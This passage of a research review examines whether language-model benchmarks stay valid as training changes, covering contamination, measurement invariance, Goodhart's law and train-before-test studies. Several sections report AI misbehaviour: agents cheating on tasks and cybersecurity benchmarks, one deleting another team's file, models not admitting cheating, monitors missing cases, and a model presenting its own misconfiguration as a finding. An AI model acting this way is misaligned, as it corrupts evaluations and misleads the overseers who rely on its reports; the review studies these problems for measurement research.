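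Some of this movement is noise, because several tasks were short. The shortest had 31 questions, and a model that gets half of those right has a standard error of 9 percentage points. But Gevers and Daelemans scored every test the same way, by comparing the probabilities a model assigns to the answer options. A shared format normally raises correlations, so the weak agreement is more striking than it would be between tests in different formats.

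The averages also hide large differences between tasks. Winogrande had a rank correlation of 0.88 with the false belief task, and TRIP also correlated well with the commonsense benchmarks. Several correlations for implicature (meaning that a speaker suggests without stating) were negative on one of the two scoring measures.

Gevers and Daelemans checked whether common sense added anything to general ability by controlling for model size, model family and scores on three other tests, of grammar, science and formal subjects such as abstract algebra. No correlation remained statistically significant after they corrected for the number of comparisons. This is not strong evidence that common sense adds nothing, because these controls leave little variation in a sample of 23 models.

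They also left out one family at a time, fitted an equation to the other five and predicted the missing family's scores. This is closer to what someone faces with a new developer's models. They compared an equation that used size and the three control tests with one that also used the commonsense scores. An R² below zero means the equation predicts worse than guessing the average.

| Task | R² without commonsense scores | R² with them |
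|---|---|---|
| False beliefs | −0.28 | 0.48 |
| TRIP | 0.04 | 0.45 |

These are large gains, and a third task, on presuppositions, also improved on both scoring measures. Three more tasks improved on only one measure, and the equations for sarcasm and for speakers' emotions never predicted better than guessing the average. Part of the gain may still come from general ability. Models with a few billion parameters probably answer graduate-level science and abstract algebra questions at close to chance, so the control tests may barely have distinguished the smaller models from one another.

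Across all the pairs, benchmarks correlated less strongly with tasks from their own domain than with tasks from other domains. Gevers and Daelemans also ran a revised version of each benchmark, with bad questions removed or the wording changed, but none of the revisions consistently improved prediction. WinoWhat, a paraphrased Winogrande, correlated only 0.35 with the false belief task, compared with 0.88 for the original.

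### Testing models on real work

The commonsense study still uses results on one set of test questions to predict results on another. GDPval is more realistic, but Epoch AI's *How close is AI to taking my job?* (February 2026) pointed out that a model had already matched industry experts on it while AI's economic effects remained muted. The article attributes this gap to the need for benchmarks that people can run quickly and often, which favors tidy tasks with a clear end. It suggests giving models the regular tasks of one workplace and judging the results by that workplace's standards.

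Epoch AI did this on a larger scale in October. According to Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, six models each had one attempt at each of 11 tasks, from designing graphics to planning research. Each model had its own workspace and Google account, and about as much background as a new employee. Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026), in *We tried to automate Epoch*, report that work by Claude Fable 5.1 and by OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra each satisfied an average of 65% of a checklist for human employees. The two models were also close on the Epoch Capabilities Index, at 166 and 169.

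A model can score 65% and still fail every task, because an employer would send work at that level back for revision. The items the model misses may also be the hard ones. In one pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra set the answer length limit so low that 22% of runs returned no answer, then reported those failures as a key finding about the models it was testing.

*How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, November 2026) tested those two models and four others on Epoch AI's work. None of them, including the two at the top of the index, met the employee standard. A high rank on the index therefore doesn't mean that a model's work is good enough to use. Epoch AI's choice of tasks may partly explain why no model passed. Hong and colleagues had removed a basic chart-making task because Fable 5.1 could usually do it, and tasks removed once models master them can't count as successes.

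A narrower score may be a better guide to a particular job. Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* splits the index by subject for the two models that tied in October. In that earlier calculation, GPT-6 Astra led Fable 5.1 overall by 166 to 164 and set a record of 170 in math, but trailed it by 164 to 167 in software engineering. A workplace that needs a lot of coding could miss that difference if it looked only at the overall index.

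Different kinds of work also favor different models. *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and colleagues, 2026) tested models on 206 tasks from fields such as chip design, law and finance, and GPT-6.2 Astra came first despite being weak at software engineering. *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* (Center for AI Safety) reports results on the Remote Labor Index, which uses freelance projects and counts only those where human judges find the AI's work at least as good as a professional's. A model that met 65% of the requirements on every project could therefore score zero. Claude Fable 5 succeeded on 15.8% of projects, nearly twice as many as Claude Opus 4.8 at 8.3%.

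### How much 11 tasks can show

An average over a few tasks is imprecise. Suppose the gap between two models varies from task to task with a standard deviation of 25 points. With 11 tasks, as in the October round, the 95% interval for the average gap extends about 17 points either way, so two models that both score 65% could have true averages that differ by that much. Giving each model several attempts would reduce the random variation within each task, but only adding tasks would give a better estimate of how the models compare on Epoch AI's work in general.

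The index could still be a good predictor of work scores even if the 17-point gap between two models with the same index is real. Suppose the index correlates 0.9 with work scores across all models, and work scores have a standard deviation of 20 points. Among models with the same index, the standard deviation would still be 20 × √(1 − 0.9²), or about 9 points. Two such models would differ by 17 points or more about one time in six.

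An index can thus separate strong models from weak ones well but be little help in choosing between the top two. Estimating how well it predicts performance at work would require many more than six models, spread over a wide range of ability. A company deciding between two leading models has a simpler problem, and it would learn more by trying both on a few dozen of its own tasks than by comparing their index scores.

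## Why might a benchmark stop being valid when training changes?

Researchers can validate a benchmark only with models that already exist. People then use it to judge later models, which developers often build with new methods. The argument that this is risky has three premises:

1. The evidence for a benchmark's validity, such as its correlations with other tests, comes from existing models.
2. A score depends on more than the construct, and some of the other causes hardly varied among those models.
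3. A new training method can change one of those causes.

A benchmark score may mean the same thing for future models, but a high correlation among past models doesn't guarantee it.

Adding more of the same models doesn't help, because a cause that never varies can't show up in a correlation. People who design tests for humans partly solve this problem by defining a population, such as English-speaking adults aged 18 to 89, and drawing a sample from it. Sühr, Dorner and colleagues (2025), in *Stop Evaluating AI with Human Tests, Develop Principled, AI-specific Tests instead*, ask what a representative sample of language models would be, given that so many descend from the same few pretrained ones. Kearns also suspects that the idea of an LLM "population" is flawed. Even with a well-defined population, no sample can include models trained by a method that nobody has invented yet.

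### A worked example

Suppose that scores on a benchmark follow this rule:

score = 40 + 10 × ability + 8 × familiarity.

Familiarity is 1 if the developer trained the model on tasks like the benchmark's, and 0 otherwise. The score tracks ability perfectly as long as no developer trains on such tasks. Then the developer of model B starts training on them, and later the developer of model A does too.

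| Model | Ability | Score when only B is familiar | Score when both are familiar |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2.5 | 65 | 73 |
| B | 2.0 | 68 | 68 |

When only B's developer trains for familiarity, B overtakes A despite being less able. Familiarity adds as many points as 0.8 units of ability, so it can reverse any smaller gap in ability. Once both developers train for familiarity, A ranks above B again.

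Comparisons with older scores stay distorted, however. Model A's score rose from 65 to 73 although its ability didn't change. Model B, at 68, outscores any older model that scored 65 without practice, even though the older model was more able. A chart of record scores would show a jump in the period when the practice spread.

Familiarity with a task weakens the correlation between score and ability more when the models are closer in ability. If familiarity adds 8 points to a model's score and half the models have it, regardless of ability, it adds 8² × 0.25 = 16 to the variance of scores. Across a wide range of models, with a standard deviation of 1 in ability, ability contributes a variance of 100 and the correlation is √(100/116), or 0.93. Among leading models, with a standard deviation of 0.3, ability contributes only 9 and the correlation is √(9/25), or 0.6. A study of many models might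 therefore find only a small drop in correlation even if familiarity had substantially reordered the leading models.

### Measurement invariance

What fails in this example is measurement invariance. Sühr and colleagues give the formal definition, from a 1993 paper by Meredith:

F(score | ability, group) = F(score | ability)

for every level of ability and every group. F is the distribution of scores, meaning how likely each score is. Once someone knows a model's ability, learning how its developer trained it should not change what score they expect, or how much they expect it to vary.

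A benchmark violates this condition when equally able models from different groups have different score distributions. For example, models with an ability of 2.0 might score 60 without practice and 68 with it. Groups can have different average scores without violating the condition, because a training method that produces more capable models should lead to higher scores.

A weaker condition, metric invariance, requires only that a given difference in ability produce the same difference in score in every group. The example meets it, since familiarity raises the starting point from 40 to 48 but leaves the slope at 10. Users can then compare two models within a group but not across groups. Correlations within a group can't reveal this problem, because adding 8 points to every score in the group doesn't change them. So a researcher could repeat a correlational study on a new generation of models,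 get the same result, and still have no evidence that old and new scores are comparable.

Sühr and colleagues doubt that invariance holds for MMLU, an exam covering dozens of subjects. It has 1,763 questions on law and 303 on chemistry, so a ten-point gain in law raises the overall average almost six times as much as the same gain in chemistry. A developer could raise a model's score considerably by fine-tuning it on legal questions, and Sühr and colleagues argue that it would be absurd to call that a rise in general intelligence.

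### Why affected questions are hard to find

Invariance can also fail on particular questions. Wallin and Huang (2026), in *Differential Item Functioning*, review methods for detecting this. Differential item functioning (DIF) means that test-takers with the same ability have different chances on a question depending on their group. In item response theory, a simple way to represent it is to add a shift for the new group:

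log odds of a correct answer = ability − difficulty + shift.

We can infer the models' abilities only from their answers. If we add 0.8 to the ability of every model in the new group and subtract 0.8 from every question's shift in easiness, all the predictions stay the same. So we can't tell from the answers alone whether the new models are more capable or the questions have become easier for them.

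Wallin and Huang illustrate this with five questions. In truth, the two groups are equally able on average, and only the last two questions favor the new group. An analyst who wrongly assumes that question 5 is unaffected gets a very different picture from the same answers:

| | Q1 | Q2 | Q3 | Q4 | Q5 | New group's lead in ability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Truth | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.6 | 0.8 | 0 |
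| Analyst's result | −0.8 | −0.8 | −0.8 | −0.2 | 0 | 0.8 |

The three sound questions now seem biased against the new group, and the group seems abler than it is.

Anchors are questions that an analyst assumes work the same way in both groups. Chen, Li and colleagues (2021), in *DIF Statistical Inference without Knowing Anchoring Items*, show that an analyst can't separate DIF from a difference in ability without anchors or some other assumption. Instead of using anchors, they choose the solution with the smallest total of absolute shifts. In the simplest models, this gives the correct answer whenever more than half of the questions are unaffected, as in the five-question example.

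Differential item functioning (DIF) analysis that minimizes the total of question-specific effects assumes that only a few questions are biased. This is sensible for a school exam with a few bad questions, but much less so for a new way of training. If practice with a format makes every question easier by 0.8, the total is smallest, at zero, when the method attributes the entire gain to ability. DIF analysis therefore can't detect an advantage that covers the whole benchmark, which is the most serious kind.

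Analysts who choose anchors from the data face the same limit. In *Does Item Response Theory Generalize Across Languages?*, Dhar, Peng and Søgaard (2026) compared translations of the same math problems using 102 models. They used as anchors the quarter of questions whose difficulty rankings varied least between languages, but rankings don't change when every question gets easier by the same amount.

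DIF tests between developers are also limited by the small number of models. Stewart, Botter and colleagues (2026), in *Searching for "Harmful Refusal"*, had HarmBench results for 81 models, but only OpenAI (21 models) and Anthropic (11) had at least eight. They sorted the models into three bands by overall tendency to refuse harmful requests, then compared the two developers within each band. A handful of questions showed differences, but most of these disappeared when they matched models on the relevant type of harm instead of overall refusal. The apparent developer effect may therefore have come from combining unlike questions. Stewart and colleagues don't rule out real differences between developers, and with groups this small they could easily have missed some.

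### Five ways to raise a score

A benchmark score can go up for quite different reasons:

- **Contamination:** the benchmark's own questions are in the training data.
- **Training on the test task:** the developer uses material that resembles the benchmark but doesn't include its questions.
- **Selection:** the developer tries several sets of training data and keeps the one that gives the best benchmark results.
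- **Exploiting the scorer:** the model gets credit without doing the task as intended.
- **Real learning:** the model improves at the construct.

These can overlap. Practice on math problems may teach both the format and some mathematics, for example.

The usual name for this problem is Goodhart's law, after a remark by the economist Charles Goodhart about monetary policy. Its popular form is that when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) distinguishes four mechanisms, which fit different items on the list.

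*Regressional* Goodhart applies to selection, because choosing the highest score means choosing partly for luck. Suppose a developer tries 20 sets of training data whose true effects have a standard deviation of 1 point, and measures each with random error that has the same standard deviation. On average, the highest-scoring set will appear about 2.6 points better than a typical one, but only about 1.3 points of that will be a real improvement.

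*Extremal* Goodhart occurs when a score moves into a range where its old relationship to what it measures no longer holds. Manheim and Garrabrant give the example of a wind gauge that reads too low in winds stronger than it was designed for. Benchmarks can have such a limit too. If 3% of the official answers are wrong, a model that reasons perfectly scores 97%, and a model that scores 99% must have matched some of the mistakes. Any of the routes could push scores into that range, but contamination is the obvious one to suspect.

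*Causal* Goodhart occurs when someone changes the score without going through the goal, or changes a cause that the score and the goal share. Contamination is the clearest case, and is like altering students' grades directly. Scoring rules can create subtler cases. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) gives the example of answer length, which may correlate with quality because informative answers tend to be longer. If a scorer rewards length, training can produce longer answers that are no better.

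Manheim and Garrabrant also describe a teacher who trains students in general test-taking skills. Scores on two tests go up, but the correlation between them probably falls, because the students now differ less in a skill that both tests require. Training models on the test task can likewise raise their scores on two benchmarks while lowering the correlation between them. This doesn't necessarily make the benchmarks less valid. If they correlated mainly because some models knew the format and others didn't, each may measure its own construct better once all the models know the format.

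In *adversarial* Goodhart, someone with different goals responds to the measure. In the standard story, which may not be true, British officials in India paid a bounty for dead cobras and people bred cobras to collect it. A developer who wants a high ranking is in a similar position to the breeders. In a sense, a model is too if training has rewarded it for passing tests by whatever means worked. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* set this mechanism aside in 2022 because the models in its experiments weren't capable enough, but current models are capable enough.

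### An experiment with contaminated training data

Contamination is the easiest of these routes to study because researchers can deliberately put test questions into the training data. Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues did this with the 5,000 test problems of MATH, a competition mathematics benchmark, in *Test Set Contamination of Generative Evaluations* (ICML 2026). MATH requires models to write out a solution, whereas most earlier experiments used tests on which models pick or supply a short answer.

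Researchers trained models with 34 million to 344 million parameters from scratch on web text that included 0 to 3,162 copies of the test set. They trained a separate model for each combination of model size and number of copies.

With up to 10 copies of the test set in the training data, scores stayed close to those of clean models, which solved almost nothing. At about 100 copies, scores rose sharply, and some heavily contaminated models got nearly everything right. That is a large amount of contamination, since the test set has about 1.4 million tokens and 100 copies equal a fifth of the smallest model's training tokens, or 2% of the largest's.

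A single copy of the test set in the training data had an effect on a finer measure, how well a model predicts the official solutions token by token. Schaeffer and colleagues estimated the best result a model could reach on this measure with unlimited compute and no test set in its training data. Almost all the models trained with one copy beat that estimate, though it is rough because it extrapolates from five small model sizes.

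To find out whether the models had learned any mathematics, the researchers changed only the wording of the problems or only the numbers. Either change brought scores back to the level of clean models, at most 0.04%, because the models had memorized the solutions.

Later training changed the scores again, sometimes in the opposite direction from ability. Fine-tuning on MATH's separate training problems improved predictions of the test solutions for models that had seen fewer than 10 copies of them, but worsened predictions for models that had seen more. On problems with changed numbers, fine-tuning improved predictions in 14 of 17 conditions. The heavily contaminated models were apparently getting better at the task in general while forgetting memorized answers. A developer who looked only at their test-set results would have concluded that fine-tuning had made them worse.

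The experiment isolates memorization well partly because its models could do little besides memorize. A leading model can solve most problems of this kind without having seen them, so contamination would add to real ability in ways this experiment couldn't measure. The experiment also trained only one model per combination, so it can't show how much results vary between training runs. The threshold of about 100 copies is therefore no guide to how much leakage a large model can tolerate, especially since larger models gained more from the same number of copies.

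### How often models exploit the scorer

Reinforcement learning rewards whatever earns a high score, so it can teach a model to exploit scorers, a problem called reward hacking. NIST, the US standards agency, notes that developers have to design training tasks carefully to keep models from settling on unintended solutions.

The newest measurements are from the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which the security startup Gray Swan launched in December 2026. Its test measures how often agents cheat on ordinary tasks. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the test has 25 scenarios in 11 environments and repeats each variant five times. One agent, asked to free up storage space, deleted a large file that another team was still using.

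Cheating rates differ widely between models. GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of runs, Gemini 4 Neon in 8.0% and Gemini 4 Hydrogen in 18.6%. The two highest rates, reported in InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026), were 50.9% for Grok 4.7 and 62.8% for Gemini 3.8 Flash. Rates can vary widely even within one company, as Google's three Gemini models range from 8.0% to 62.8%.

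*Every Model Cheats* (Kouremetis, 2026) directly measured how much cheating inflates scores on a capability benchmark, which Gray Swan's test doesn't show. It audited every run of 22 models on 23 cybersecurity tasks. With no instruction against cheating, the models passed 41.5% of the tasks on average, but only 26.1% without cheating. Some models' pass rates were up to five times their honest rates. Strict warnings cut the rate of cheating from 33.0% to 8.5%, so what this benchmark measures depends partly on the prompt's wording.

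Cheating can distort benchmark rankings when models differ in how often they cheat or how often it works. Suppose two models each pass 40% of tasks, but one cheated on 5% of its passes and the other on 50%. Their honest pass rates are 38% and 20%. *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*, by the British government's AI testing institute (AISI), found no clear relation between a model's capability and how often it tried to cheat on cybersecurity tasks. AISI concludes that training techniques, including alignment training, substantially shape this behavior. If that is right, a new training method could change scores on these tasks without changing the skill they are supposed to measure.

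Evaluators can do more about cheating than about familiarity, because cheating often leaves evidence in the record of what the model did, while a practiced answer looks like any other correct answer. AISI reviews these records by hand before publishing capability results. But its automated monitor can miss cases, and the models didn't reliably admit to cheating when asked.

### Could broader training make scores more valid?

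New training methods may well make benchmarks more valid in many cases. In the worked example, scores became misleading when only some developers trained for the task. Among leading models, the correlation between score and ability fell from 1 to 0.6, but it would return to 1 once all developers did the same training. If all developers teach their models to follow instructions and handle many formats, fewer models will fail a reasoning test because they misunderstood what kind of answer it required.

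Averaging over many benchmarks can also help, because real ability raises all the scores while a trick may raise only one. Suppose the leading models take 16 benchmarks whose scores depend on ability and familiarity in the same way, and familiarity with one benchmark is unrelated to familiarity with the others. Averaging the scores cuts the variance due to familiarity to a sixteenth of what it is on a single benchmark, which raises the correlation with ability from 0.6 to 0.95. But if the same developers train for all 16, so that each model is equally familiar with every benchmark, averaging doesn't reduce this variance and the correlation stays at 0.6.

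Goodhart's law can also be weaker than its usual statement suggests. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) analyzes a simple model in which a measure equals the goal plus an error. When the errors follow a normal distribution, the effect is very weak, so picking the highest scores remains a reasonable way to find the best models. The effect can be strong when very large errors are common enough. If the errors have a power-law distribution with a thicker tail than the goal's, the measure and the goal are negatively correlated among the top scores.

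Which case applies to benchmarks depends on how scores rise. In the example, familiarity adds at most 8 points, so a much more capable model still scores higher. Contamination took some of Schaeffer and colleagues' models from almost no correct answers to almost all correct, and a few such models could take the top places on a leaderboard. The advantage shrank when the researchers trained contaminated models for longer on new text, which made the copied questions a smaller share of the training data.

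Broad training is therefore most likely to improve a benchmark's validity when developers broaden their training in similar ways and exclude the test questions from it. If one company concentrates on science problems and another on office work, their models will again differ in familiarity with the benchmark's tasks, however much training each company does.

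## How much do scores and rankings depend on practice for the test?

Outsiders can't make every developer train the same way, but they can give copies of many models the same extra training before testing them. If one model leads another only because it has had more practice with a task, equal practice should remove the lead.

Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt (2025), in *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence*, tried this on models with very different training histories. They define "training on the test task" as any use of knowledge about the evaluation tasks in training a model. Some developers do this openly, such as Qwen's, who put instructions and answers into the pretraining text. Others do it indirectly, such as the developers of Gemma and Llama 3, who chose their mixtures of pretraining text after many trials on benchmarks. The paper treats all of this as acceptable,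 or at least unavoidable, unlike training on the test questions themselves.

### Older and newer models with equal compute

The study tested 56 base models, with between 70 million and 70 billion parameters, on MMLU and GSM8K. Base models have had pretraining but no separate fine-tuning. The researchers divided the 56 models into those from before and after November 2023, because developers' reports began to mention training on test tasks around then.

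Newer models often have more compute behind them, so a plain comparison of averages would be unfair. The researchers instead fitted this formula to each benchmark:

accuracy = chance + slope × max(0, log compute − threshold) + gap × newer.

"Newer" is 1 for models trained after November 2023 and 0 for the rest. Chance is the score from guessing, which is 25% on MMLU's four-option questions. Accuracy stays at chance until compute reaches the threshold, then rises by a fixed number of points for every tenfold increase in compute. If the threshold is 10²² calculations and the slope is 15 points per tenfold increase, an older model trained with 10²³ calculations has an expected MMLU score of 40%. The gap is the number of points added to that expected score for a newer model with the same compute.

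The estimated gap was 7.3 percentage points on MMLU and 19.1 on GSM8K. This made it look as though developers had learned to get much more out of the same compute.

The researchers then fine-tuned all the models for three passes over the same task data, which was about 100,000 questions from other multiple-choice tests for MMLU and about 600,000 math problems with solutions for GSM8K. Afterward the gap was half a point on each benchmark and no longer statistically significant, and on MMLU it slightly favored the older models. The older models had gained far more from the practice, often rising from chance by ten points or more.

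The fine-tuning settings may have suited the older models better. Several models, most of them newer, got worse with the standard learning rate (the size of each adjustment during training) and needed a lower one. To check for this bias, the researchers tried five learning rates on each newer model and kept its best result, but didn't change the older models' settings. Even with this advantage, the newer models led by only half a point on MMLU.

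A gap that isn't statistically significant can still be real. A related analysis in the paper estimates the remaining difference on GSM8K at 0.0 points, but with a standard error of 3.2, so the 95% interval extends about 6 points either way. The interval for MMLU extends less than 2 points either way. Newer models could therefore have a modest real advantage in math, though one much smaller than 19 points.

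### Two checks on the explanation

In the first check, Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues used only older models, which ruled out effects peculiar to newer ones. They left one copy of each model alone and trained another on the task data for a single pass. The trained copies scored 8.6 points higher on MMLU and 22.3 points higher on GSM8K, slightly more than the gaps between older and newer models. When they trained both sets further, the gap fell to 0.6 points on each benchmark.

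This check shows that practice has a large enough effect to explain the newer models' lead, and that equal training can cancel a head start. It doesn't prove that the newer models' lead came from practice, because another cause could have produced a lead of the same size.

For the second check, the researchers rewrote the questions from two tests, HellaSwag and ARC (a set of school science questions), in MMLU's style, with four lettered options. Evaluators normally score both tests without showing the model the answer options. They calculate the probability the model assigns to each option as a continuation of the question, and count the most probable one as its answer. The table gives the gap between older and newer models in percentage points.

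| Benchmark | Usual format | Lettered options | Lettered options after equal training |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC | 0.1 | 12.0 | 1.4 |
| HellaSwag | 1.2 | 11.4 | 0.9 |

Contamination is an unlikely explanation for this pattern. The questions are the same in both formats, so a model that had memorized them should have had an advantage in the usual format too. Greater knowledge is also unlikely to be the main cause, for the same reason. And the change works in reverse: when the researchers scored MMLU without showing the options, its gap fell to under a point. Newer models seem to have done better on MMLU largely because they were better at answering multiple-choice questions. (Scoring without the options would, however, miss any real improvement in weighing alternatives against each other.)

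The math result is harder to interpret because GSM8K has no such check, as its questions never had answer options. A model that trains on 600,000 math problems gets used to the format, but it may also learn some mathematics. The experiment shows that this kind of training can account for the newer models' lead on GSM8K, but not that the lead came only from familiarity with the format.

### Harder benchmarks and changed rankings

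The researchers repeated the comparison on five harder benchmarks that Hugging Face had chosen for the second version of its leaderboard, partly to avoid contamination. They reused the models they had already fine-tuned, so none of the practice was designed for these tests.

| Benchmark | Newer models' lead (points) | After equal training |
|---|---|---|
| MMLU Pro (ten answer options) | 3.6 | 2.4 |
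| BIG-Bench Hard | 2.5 | 1.5 |
| MATH, hardest level | 1.6 | 1.3 |
| MuSR (reasoning) | 1.5 | 0.0 |
| GPQA (expert science questions) | 1.4 | 0.2 |

Hugging Face had considered GPQA especially safe from contamination because its makers restrict access to the questions, and MuSR because it was new. Newer models still outscored older ones on both, but the lead disappeared after practice with other multiple-choice questions. Keeping test questions secret therefore does little to stop such practice from affecting how models compare.

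On MMLU Pro and MATH, equal training reduced the newer models' lead, but it remained statistically significant. The researchers suggest that the practice didn't match these tests closely enough, since most of the multiple-choice practice questions had four options and MMLU Pro has ten. When they cut MMLU Pro to four options, equal training reduced the lead from 4.9 points to 1.6, which was no longer significant. They didn't run a similar test for MATH, where the newer models may have been better.

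Equal practice also reordered the models. In an earlier version of the paper (Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt, 2024), models moved an average of 4.8 places out of 56 on MMLU and 7.7 on GSM8K. One model moved 21 places. Before equal training, the Qwen 1.5 models scored much higher than Llama 2 models with similar compute, while the Pythia models, whose training text probably contained little that resembled the tests, scored no better than chance at any size. Afterward, the scores of all three families followed nearly the same line when plotted against compute.

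The Pythia result also matters for forecasting. Researchers call some abilities emergent because small models show no sign of them and larger models suddenly do. Among the older models, MMLU scores began to rise at about 10²² calculations. After 64,000 practice questions, the rise began at about 6 × 10²⁰, or about 6% as much compute. Some of the apparent suddenness arose because small models couldn't handle the test without practice, regardless of what they knew.

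### Train-before-test on 24 benchmarks

If unequal practice moves models up and down on each benchmark separately, it should also make model rankings differ between benchmarks. Zhang, Dominguez-Olmedo and Hardt (2026), in *Train-before-Test Harmonizes Language Model Rankings*, tested this with 61 models and 24 benchmarks. The 37 base models and 24 instruction-tuned models came from six families and had between 70 million and 14 billion parameters.

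Train-before-test means giving every model the same task-specific training before comparing scores. The researchers fine-tuned each model separately on up to 50,000 of each benchmark's training questions, which produced 1,464 fine-tuned models. Each time, they tried three learning rates, used a separate set of questions to choose the best version, and tested that version on the benchmark's test questions.

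Kendall's tau between two benchmarks averaged 0.52 without the extra training and 0.76 with it, and agreement improved for 274 of the 276 pairs of benchmarks. Sixty-one models make 1,830 pairs, so the number of model pairs that two typical benchmarks ranked in opposite orders fell from about 440 to about 220. The largest change was for NQ-Open, on which models answer factual questions in their own words. Its average tau with the other benchmarks rose from 0.23 to 0.74.

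Giving the models five worked examples in the prompt, a much weaker form of practice, raised the average only to 0.61. This fits the idea that more practice helps more.

The choice of benchmarks may have affected these figures a little. The researchers dropped five benchmarks on which more than a fifth of the models failed to improve with training, which could favor their method. They also dropped one whose original ranking conflicted with nearly all the others, which works against their method because it raises agreement before training.

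Before training, the two math benchmarks, GSM8K and MathQA, agreed with each other less (0.55) than math benchmarks agreed with commonsense ones (0.64). After training, they agreed at 0.84, while average agreement between math and any other category was at most 0.77. GSM8K requires a written solution and MathQA is multiple choice. Equal practice apparently revealed something specific to mathematics that this difference in format had hidden. Higher agreement within a category than across categories would support discriminant validity, but this result rests on one pair of benchmarks. In most other categories, agreement within the category was about the same as agreement with the others.

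Equal training also raised the first principal component's share of the variance in scores from 70% to 86%, and to 93% among the Qwen models alone. Zhang and colleagues conclude that one factor dominates what they call model potential, and that the smaller components in ordinary scores may reflect how much each model happened to practice each task.

### Is the single component just model size?

The largest models in the study had 200 times as many parameters as the smallest, and Llama 3 8B had about 5,700 times as much training compute as the smallest Pythia model. Ranges this wide raise agreement between almost any two tests.

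The range of model sizes was the same before and after training, so it can't by itself explain why the benchmarks agree more. But it can explain what they agree on once differences in practice are gone. Suppose, as in the earlier case, that two unrelated skills both grow with compute. Log compute has a variance of 4, and each score also varies independently with familiarity (variance 3) and everything else (variance 1). The scores then correlate at 4/8, or 0.5. Equal practice removes the familiarity term and raises the correlation to 4/5, or 0.8, even though the two skills still share nothing except compute.

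Among models of similar size, with a compute variance of only 0.25, the same step would raise the correlation from 0.06 to 0.2. So if compute is the main thing the benchmarks share, agreement should be much lower among models of similar size, even after equal training. Zhang and colleagues grouped the models by size and report these averages of Kendall's tau:

| Parameters | Before training | After equal training |
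|---|---|---|
| Under 1 billion | 0.38 | 0.65 |
| 1 to 2 billion | 0.53 | 0.56 |
| 2 to 3 billion | 0.45 | 0.70 |
| 6 to 7 billion | 0.34 | 0.42 |
| 7 to 8 billion | 0.19 | 0.28 |
| 9 to 10 billion | 0.15 | 0.43 |
| All models | 0.52 | 0.76 |

Equal training raised agreement between benchmarks in every size group, so it does more than sort models by size. But above 6 billion parameters, agreement stayed well below the overall figure. At 7 to 8 billion, tau was 0.28, which means that two benchmarks ordered only 64% of model pairs the same way, compared with 50% for unrelated benchmarks. Some of the disagreement may be random error, because models of similar size have similar scores.

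The eight models in the Pythia family were trained on the same amount of text but differed in size by a factor of more than 170. Their average agreement rose from 0.25 to 0.88. The seven models in the Yi family differed in compute by less than a factor of two, and their agreement rose only from 0.25 to 0.30.

Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that potential correlates strongly with pretraining compute, but they reply that grouping models by size removes the main signal that distinguishes them. This is the same objection made earlier to adjusting scores for size, and their data can't settle it either. But the answer makes little practical difference to someone choosing among several models of about 7 billion parameters. Even after equal preparation, a model's rank on one benchmark is a weak guide to its rank on another.

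### Practice without an answer key

Train-before-test needs training data, and the choice of data affects the result. Wang and Heckel (2026), in *Test-time RL alignment exposes task familiarity artifacts in LLM benchmarks*, fine-tuned one small math model on 1,000 examples from each of four sources. Its accuracy on MATH500, a set of 500 problems from the MATH benchmark, differed by more than 16 points across sources. Some tests, such as the AIME math competition, have no official training set.

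Their alternative, test-time reinforcement learning alignment, lets a model practice on the benchmark's own questions, using the known answer to only one of them. In the first stage, the model attempts that question repeatedly, and training rewards the correct attempts. This teaches it what kind of response the test requires. In the second stage, it answers each of the other questions 32 times. The most common answer to each is treated as correct without being checked, and training rewards the attempts that match it.

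The first stage matters because majority voting can reward a model for giving the same answer repeatedly, even when that answer is wrong. Without that stage, one model that practiced on medical cases learned to diagnose appendicitis in 99.93% of its responses, and its accuracy was 25%.

After both stages, the rank correlation between GSM8K and MathQA rose from 0.58 to 0.91, similar to what ordinary train-before-test achieves. On GSM8K with one small model, the method took 6.6 times as long as plain testing, compared with 32 times for fine-tuning on the usual math data.

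To check whether practicing on the test questions was too close to contamination, the researchers let models practice on half of MATH500 and tested them on both halves. Accuracy was nearly the same on each, so the models hadn't merely settled on answers to particular questions.

Wang and Heckel then tested reasoning models that several research groups had fine-tuned from Qwen2.5-Math, a base model specialized in mathematics. Many of the groups had used reinforcement learning. In the published results for the 7-billion-parameter version, these variants beat the base model by an average of 27 points. After every model had gone through the alignment procedure, the difference nearly vanished, and the base model outscored several of the variants. DeepSeek-R1-Distill was an exception and kept a consistent lead. Its developers had trained it on solutions written by a much stronger model, so it may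 have learned methods that the base model couldn't find by practicing alone.

The 27-point figure is less reliable than the result after alignment, because the scores before alignment came from other groups' papers and the later ones from the researchers' own tests. In a comparison with Llama models, a base model scored 0.6% on MATH500 in the published results and 40.5% after alignment, while a variant called Oat-Zero fell from 50.0% to 46.3%. Extra practice probably didn't make Oat-Zero worse at math, so some of the change may come from different testing conditions. The tests also cut off answers at 3,072 tokens, which could lower the scores of models that reason at length.

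The alignment procedure may make a model more reliable on problems it can already sometimes solve. Suppose a base model gives the right answer to a problem in 14 of 32 attempts, a score of 44%, and no wrong answer comes up more than 5 times. After training toward its most common answer, it might be right every time. The model could evidently find the answer before, so it has gained ability only in the sense that it is more reliable, but someone with a single attempt would much prefer the trained version. Reinforcement learning may have made the reasoning variants more reliable in much the same way. If so, their lead was a real difference between the models as released, and it disappeared because the base model received similar training.

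### Does equal practice reveal ability or the capacity to learn?

All these experiments compare models after training them, so a model can rank higher either because it already had the ability or because it learns quickly. Suppose model A scores 60 before practice and 80 after it, while model B goes from 70 to 75. After equal practice, A ranks first. If the practice only made A familiar with the format, 80 is a better estimate of what A could do from the start. If it taught A the subject, then B was more able at the start and A is the better learner.

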